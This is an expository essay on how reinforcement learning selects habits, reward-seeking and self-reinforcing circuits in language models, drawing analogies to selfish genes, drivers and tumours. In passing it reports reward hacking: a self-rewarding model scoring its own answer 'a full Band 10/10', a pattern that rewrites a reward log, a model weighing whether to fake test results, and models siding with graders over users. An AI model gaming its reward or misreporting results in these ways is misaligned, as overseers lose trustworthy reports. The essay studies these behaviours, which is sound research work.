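Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models that have already learned from a large body of text. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model's present behaviour therefore affects what it learns from next. Training can reward only solutions the model tries, and the more often it tries one, the more chances that solution has to earn a reward. As with a deep Q-network's targets, the first-order argument doesn't cover this influence on later updates.

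We can treat the attempts as a population. Suppose that a fraction $p_i$ of them are of type $i$ and earn a reward of $r_i$, and that the average reward is $\bar r$. In the simplest model, called replicator dynamics, the fraction changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(r_i - \bar r).$$

Suppose that some attempts include a habit, such as restating the question at length. Summing this equation over all types with the habit shows that the habit's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward, which is again the first term of the Price equation. A habit can therefore spread without causing any reward, as long as it tends to occur in rewarded attempts.

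Suppose that success is worth 1 and that the habit costs 0.1.

| Type of attempt | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and success | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Habit only | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Success only | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.45. Attempts with the habit earn 0.7 on average, and those without it earn 0.2. The habit's covariance with success is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and its reward penalty of 0.1 reduces this by $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. The result is $+0.125$, so the habit spreads despite the penalty. It would spread with any penalty below 0.6.

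In this model the habit spreads at first and then declines. Its frequency rises from 50% to about 72% after 3.5 units of time, when 96% of attempts succeed. Few failures then remain for successful attempts to displace, and the main difference is that succeeding without the habit earns 0.1 more than succeeding with it. The habit falls back to 50% after about 14 units and to 17% after 30. If success were impossible without the habit, training would never separate the two.

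The habit resembles a passenger gene. It gains because it accompanies success and in spite of its cost, so it doesn't defect.

### Testing the Price equation on language models

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for a language model's outputs. If $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an output, and $s$ measures some trait of that output, the average trait changes by

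$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

If $s$ measures activity inside the model, the update can change $s$ itself, and a further term is then needed. The covariance is enough for a trait of the output, such as agreeing with the user, because the output has that trait whichever version of the model wrote it. The researchers call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes its frequency through this covariance even though the reward doesn't target it.

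The experiments began with a table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible responses. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and some had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more frequent when it was more common among good responses than bad ones, and less frequent when the reverse was true.

They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt suggested an answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. A suggestion that is usually correct is a useful shortcut, so the model might learn to follow it. They tested the model on 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much the suggestions influenced its answers. The change in this influence over 100 updates closely matched the total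 they calculated from the covariances.

The equation has to hold here, because the researchers calculated $\omega$ by comparing the model before and after each update. The agreement therefore confirms only that a limited sample of outputs can measure the covariance accurately, which is useful for monitoring. It doesn't explain why some outputs became more likely than others. In the worked example reward alone decided this, but an update to a real network also changes the probability of outputs that weren't sampled for it.

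### Head starts in reinforcement learning

A behaviour can also gain from being common already. In July 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in which each possible action has a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely. Training changes the score of action $i$ at the rate

$$p_i(r_i - \bar r).$$

Replicator dynamics would change the score by $r_i - \bar r$ alone. The extra factor $p_i$ is there because a model learns about an action only when it tries it. If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger update, and Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two keeps growing. (The router's early favourite in a mixture-of-experts model gains in much the same way.)

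Suppose a neural network solves a task by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Under replicator dynamics, A would stay twice as common as B. In Geodesic's model, by the time 99% of attempts succeed, about 92% use A and 7% use B. Chance can also create a head start, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. Even if two methods start out equally common, one can end up much more common than the other.

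The extra factor makes the habit harder to remove, even though the habit lowers reward. At the start of the earlier example, the score for success with the habit rises at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.18$, which increases its lead over the score for success without the habit, which rises at $0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.055$.

That lead is temporary. In the smooth version of the model, training eventually settles on the action with the highest reward. Geodesic considers an AI that can complete 80% of its tasks properly but can always get the full reward by a trick. If the trick is rare enough at first, the AI learns to do the tasks properly and switches to the trick later, though a training run might stop before the switch.

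Two ways of reasoning that lead to the same action also get the same reward. Geodesic gives the example of a language model that completes coding tasks either to help the user or to earn a high reward. Because both motives are rewarded equally during training, whichever is more common at the start gains on the other, and they may lead to different behaviour later in new situations. Geodesic warns that none of this proves language models behave the same way. Geodesic's simplified model has a single task and a handful of actions, and its details depend on how the scores determine the probabilities.

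In an experiment closer to EURISKO, the model sets its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the program asked the model for a score from 0 to 9 and used that score as the reward. The program rewarded the scoring reply only for giving a valid number, not for giving a higher one. But any style of answer that led the model to score itself more highly would still spread.

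All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, even though they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some models wrote declarations of love for the universe, some outputs were hyphenated word salad, and one model wrote that its own answer was a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes this as a toy project, but it shows that outputs can raise their own reward when the model controls the scoring. It is harder to judge whether those outputs made the model worse, because the training had no other standard of success.

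### Which patterns does reward select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, applies this reasoning to computations inside an AI. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is the difference between the AI's actions with and without it. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it.

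The post describes a coding model whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a score from another model. A pattern that makes the code pass more tests gains influence. A pattern that changes the reward recorded in a log file gains none if training doesn't read that file. But it would gain influence if the easiest way to raise the recorded number were to pass more tests, because that also raises the real reward. Selection therefore depends on a pattern's effects in that training set-up.

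Many patterns can produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them a model acquires. According to the post, that also depends on which patterns the model learned from text beforehand and how simple or fast each one is. Developers select again when they test a model and decide whether to release it. A pattern that gained influence in training can lose it then, much as selection among organisms can remove a gene that gained an advantage within them.

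Researchers have paid particular attention to reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example by considering whether to fake its test results, reasoning that the grader would notice, and doing the work properly.

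*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, models when reward-seeking should spread. Let $p$ be the fraction of attempts that involve it, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the success rates with and without it. For a single task, the model is close to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0).$$

If reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 1,000 and raises the success rate by 0.2, it takes about 35 units of time to reach half of all attempts. Meanwhile, the model gets better at each approach it uses, and improves faster at the one it uses more. Ordinary skill may therefore catch up before then, which removes the advantage of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can also start with no advantage and become more common because the model improves at it faster.

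Suppose a model trains on many tasks, and what it learns about reward-seeking in one carries over to every other at a tenth of the strength. With 101 tasks, reward-seeking then improves 11 times as fast in each task as it would with one. A trick that works in only one task does not benefit from training on the others. According to the post, more varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting frequency.

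This depends on reward-seeking being useful across tasks and carrying over between them at least as well as ordinary skill does. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward, probably carries over well too. The post also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

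*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of an unwanted trait. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking.

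Evidence from trained models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

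### Is it a part or a behaviour that spreads?

The things that multiply in these models are attempts, and a single network produces all of them. A habit that becomes more common is therefore first of all a behaviour of the whole network, like a trick that a dog performs more often after getting food for it. The dog's brain must have changed, but not necessarily because one part grew at the expense of the others.

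One experiment by Soubki and colleagues illustrates the gap. They trained a model on arithmetic problems while tracking features, which are recurring patterns in its internal activity. To keep the measurement consistent, they let training change only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the circuits that produced those features stayed the same. If a feature became more active on average, it was because the model was writing different text.

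*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) comes closer to finding parts that change. It reports that reinforcement learning altered the features of several models only slightly and gradually, and that most of the change was in late-layer features related to formatting. Adjusting these features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, so a small set of features can evidently account for much of what training changes. But these features grew as the model's performance improved, whereas defecting features would grow at the expense of performance.

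Some researchers avoid choosing between parts and behaviours. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues for describing models this way because it may better match what training does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations as high-level features between its input and its choice of words, which training may reinforce along with the output. Both ideas are reasonable, but a pattern in this sense could be spread over most of the network. Treating it as a part would require finding the weights that produce it and checking that removing them removes the behaviour.

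To defect, such a part would have to gain by lowering the reward. Suppose that two circuits, A and B, each control half of a model's attempts and succeed 80% of the time. If A could make half of B's successful attempts fail, B's success rate would drop to 40% and the average to 60%. A's attempts would then be above average, so training would make them more common. *Segregation Distorter* spreads in a similar way, by killing rival sperm.

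A can spoil B's attempts only if it is active during them. When an attempt fails, training makes that output less likely, which tends to weaken whatever helped produce it, including the sabotage. The poison of a *wtf* gene isn't corrected in this way, because the spores it kills don't carry the gene.

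## When can a selfish part be said to have goals?

In the example of the two circuits, we naturally say that A spoils B's attempts in order to win. Biologists often describe selfish genes and tumours in the same way. Defection, as defined earlier, involves no aims, but talking about a part's goals could still be justified if it helped us predict what the part will do, or if the part had something that worked like a goal.

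### Unity of purpose

Philosophers use "agential thinking" to mean describing an evolved thing as if it were an agent with a goal. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say they do this because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this. The explanation is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved, and it is misleading only if taken as a description of what happens inside the bee.

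A biologist could also say that egg-eating has a function. Okasha argues that this is a weaker claim than saying the animal has a goal, because a function belongs to a single trait and a goal belongs to the whole animal. To speak of an animal's goal, we have to assume that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one end, usually leaving more offspring. He calls this condition unity of purpose. As with a person, the animal's goals have to fit together and its actions have to further them.

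The behavior of an ant infected with a liver fluke serves conflicting goals. The ant forages normally, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and take in the fluke. The driving X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* creates a similar conflict in males. Most of a male's traits help him reproduce, but this chromosome destroys his Y-bearing sperm. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, but we couldn't explain the killing by what the mouse is trying to achieve.

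In such cases it can help to treat the gene as the agent instead. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Wilson explains that Okasha's only basis for doing so is that some of a gene's effects evolved because they benefited the gene. Genes don't direct their behaviour towards an endpoint or adjust it to their surroundings. The clearest examples are genes that harm the organism. Some flowering plants make no pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, which plants usually inherit through the seed. This sterility is much easier to understand as a goal of those genes than as a goal of the plant.

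Wilson objects that we don't have to stop treating the plant as the agent and treat the gene as one instead. We could say that the plant tolerates the sterility, much as people remain agents despite conflicting aims. If unity comes in degrees, it gives no exact point at which to stop treating the organism as the agent. He also suspects that genes qualify as unified too easily, since we credit them with only one purpose, outcompeting their rivals. He is right that there is no sharp rule, but the effect on the mitochondrial genes explains why sterility spread, and saying that the plant tolerates it does not.

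### What a gene would maximise

Gardner and Ubeda treat all genes as agents, whether or not they harm the organism. In their account, a gene's agenda is to maximise its inclusive fitness, the relatedness-weighted reproductive success of its carrier and of everyone the carrier affects. If a change in the carrier alters the success of individual $j$ by $\Delta\alpha_j$, and $r_j$ is the relatedness, the gene's inclusive fitness changes by

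$$\Delta H = \sum_j r_j\,\Delta\alpha_j.$$

Selection favours the gene that causes the change if $\Delta H$ is positive.

In the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, the biologist David Queller gives an example of how much time this saves. Suppose that a gene variant gives a full sibling one more offspring and a half-sibling three fewer. Weighting these effects by relatedness, which is one half for the full sibling and one quarter for the half-sibling, gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac14$, so the variant won't spread. A full genetic model would take much longer to give the same answer.

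The method also works for drivers. Suppose a parent would have ten offspring without drive, so each of its genes would reach five of them on average. If a driver reaches 90% of offspring but cuts fertility by 30%, the parent has seven offspring, and 6.3 of them carry the driver on average. A gene on another chromosome now reaches 3.5, and the ordinary allele paired with the driver reaches 0.7. The driver therefore "favours" drive and the other genes "oppose" it.

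This restates the earlier condition for a rare driver, $2k(1-s) > 1$. If we already know a driver's effects, describing it as an agent adds no predictions to those we get by counting carriers. But agent language is quicker to reason with, and it draws attention to which other genes might evolve to suppress the driver.

Gardner and Ubeda accept that scraps of nucleic acid don't literally have agendas, but they defend the analogy because it helps biologists make and test predictions. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, reports that Gardner has also argued that scientists should judge a concept by its usefulness rather than its philosophical tidiness. Veit replies that a concept can be popular among scientists without being useful.

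### Dennett and Godfrey-Smith

Godfrey-Smith doubts the analogy is harmless. In his 2009 book, he borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He thinks stories about tiny agents with agendas have an unusual psychological pull, and he counts selfish genes among them, along with demonic possession and Freud's id.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends the practice in his review of the book. He has long argued for the "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He sees no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it, so he judges the description by whether it helps. He argues that a molecular biologist who studies the arms race between transposons and their hosts gains a good deal by thinking about strategy. He complains that the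 book contains no example of a biologist whom such thinking led astray.

In his reply, Godfrey-Smith concedes that he hasn't compared the successes and failures of agential thinking. He says he objects to treating evolution itself as a contest between agents, not to studying adaptation. He then gives a case where looking for a selfish beneficiary leads to the wrong answer.

The case comes from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In an asexual population, gene variants A and B each make their carrier produce a chemical that benefits its neighbour. No organism can carry both, because the combination is lethal. Carriers of A live next to carriers of B, and organisms with neither variant live next to each other. Suppose that producing the chemical lowers the producer's fitness by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. Every producer gains 2 overall and every non-producer gains nothing,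 so A and B both spread, even though the help that A provides never reaches another copy of A. If such help could evolve only when copies of the helping gene received it, both variants would disappear.

This is a good objection to careless agential thinking. Someone more careful would notice that A's carriers receive help from B's, call it reciprocity, and get the right answer. Godfrey-Smith responds that calling A and B partners adds nothing to the facts about who lives next to whom and who helps whom. The example doesn't show how often biologists make the careless mistake, so it doesn't refute Dennett's practical defence. But it does show that asking "who benefits?" can mislead someone who expects the answer to be a single gene.

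### Three tests for a goal

These positions suggest different tests. One is whether the part acquired its features because they helped it to persist or multiply. Another is whether describing the part as having goals helps us predict what it will do, which is roughly the standard that Dennett and Gardner apply.

A third test is whether the part can reach the same end by different means. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha discusses, held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from various starting points and adjusts internally when disturbed. Such behaviour is not enough by itself, because a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. A stricter version comes from experiments on rats that press a lever for food. If a rat stops pressing after researchers make the food unattractive, the food was probably its goal, but if it keeps pressing, the pressing is a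 habit.

Okasha warns that even very flexible behavior can have a simple cause. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way, as if they had planned a route. Researchers found in experiments that the spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view.

### A transposon, a driver and a tumour

A working transposon passes the test of history, since its enzyme and the ends that the enzyme recognises evolved because copies with them multiplied. But we can predict its behaviour well from goals only if we assign them to the right agent. Copies with broken enzyme genes can wipe out a whole family of transposons, as happened to *mariner*. If the family were trying to last, we would expect its members to keep those genes intact. Gardner and Ubeda avoid the mistake of treating the family as the agent because they define a gene as one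 physical piece of DNA and not as all its copies together. A single copy is not flexible, though, because it doesn't switch to another way of spreading when the host silences it.

The *t* haplotype of mice can more reasonably be treated as a unit, because mice inherit its driving genes together and whatever spreads one spreads the others. Asking where the haplotype would do best also leads to the useful guess that its carriers should leave crowded populations, and the simulations mentioned earlier support this. However, the haplotype also carries harmful passenger mutations, so its unity is incomplete.

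Drivers fail the test of flexibility. An agent trying to reach the next generation would stop killing if crossing-over put it on a "suicide chromosome". The killing gene of *Segregation Distorter* has only one effect on sperm, and has it whether or not its chromosome benefits, so it would go on killing and destroy the sperm that carry it.

Tumours are harder to judge. Many regrow after a drug has killed most of their cells, and the usual explanation is that a few cells were already resistant and then multiplied. This selection among cells can make the tumour look persistent and flexible in pursuing a goal even if no individual cell has changed its behaviour, much as a simple rule makes the spider look as if it is planning.

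An ordinary tumour is probably too disunited to count as one agent, because its clones compete and some of its cells cheat the others. If the tumour as a whole were pursuing growth, it would prevent any cheating that slowed its growth. A single clone is a better candidate, at least until its cells diverge. The contagious tumour of dogs may be better still, because selection among tumours in different dogs can favour those whose cells spread well together.

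Even a clone's goal could extend only to the end of its host's life. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, concludes from this that cancer involves no conflict between levels of selection in the strict genetic sense. In his reply, Okasha distinguishes one process of selection at two levels from two separate processes that can affect each other, and he classes cancer as the second. In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2021), he argues that we can still describe cancer as a conflict between cells and organisms, because cancer is presumed to be linked to how multicellular life evolved.

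Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, accept such language more readily, and report a growing recognition that genes and cells, like organisms, can be thought to hold agendas. The evidence supports this if it means only that selection has given some genes and cells features that promote their own spread. For a stronger claim, Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes that talk of agency should be indispensable to an explanation. By that standard, none of the three parts is an agent, because we can explain each of them in terms of copying, killing or cell division. Some philosophers doubt that even whole organisms meet this standard. *Biological agency* rejects the claim that organisms' agency lies beyond what bodily mechanisms and natural selection can explain.

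### One expert, three answers

AI researchers face a similar choice of standards. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, summarises another of Okasha's papers to try to clarify what AI researchers mean by "agency". The three tests can give different results for a subnetwork, such as an expert that benefits from routing collapse.

In Kiselev's model of a router with two experts, suppose the feedback has a strength of 4 and chance has given one expert 98% of the tokens. A bias of 0.5 towards the other expert lowers this share to about 96%, but it returns to 98% when the bias ends. If an engineer resets the router so that the first expert receives only 60% of the tokens, its share also climbs back to 98%. Someone who said that the expert wants tokens would have predicted all of this correctly.

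The prediction fails if the engineer resets the expert's share to 40%. An expert that wanted tokens would try to recover, but the feedback now favours its rival, and its share falls to 2%. The feedback equation predicts both results. Describing the expert as having a goal is therefore useful only as a rough summary, and only while the expert is ahead.

The test of history gives a different answer. If the two experts were identical at the start, no feature of the leader explains why it won. Dennett notes in his review that selection is no better than chance when success doesn't depend on a thing's own character. If the leader won because it made better predictions, training strengthened it for lowering the network's loss. That would give it a function in the network, like a heart's in a body, but not a goal of its own. If we stretched the test to count an expert whose past share of tokens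 caused its present share, a river that deepens its own channel would also pass.

The expert also fails the test of flexibility. It affects its supply of tokens only through the router's scores. If engineers fix the routing so that each expert receives half of the tokens, the expert just processes what arrives. A flexible part would change its output in some way that regained the tokens. To check for this, researchers could block one way of gaining tokens at a time and see whether the part found another. They could also make extra tokens useless to the part, as with the rat's food, and see whether it stopped competing for them.

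A subnetwork could also pass the test of flexibility but fail the test of history. Suppose ordinary training produced a planning circuit that could reach a given result in many ways. The circuit would meet Nagel's conditions far better than any transposon does, but it would have developed because its plans lowered the loss, with no selection for its own persistence.

Flexibility is probably the most informative of the three for an engineer who wants to restrain a part. Load balancing works on the self-reinforcing expert because the expert can gain tokens only through the router. It would be less reliable against a part that had other ways to gain them.
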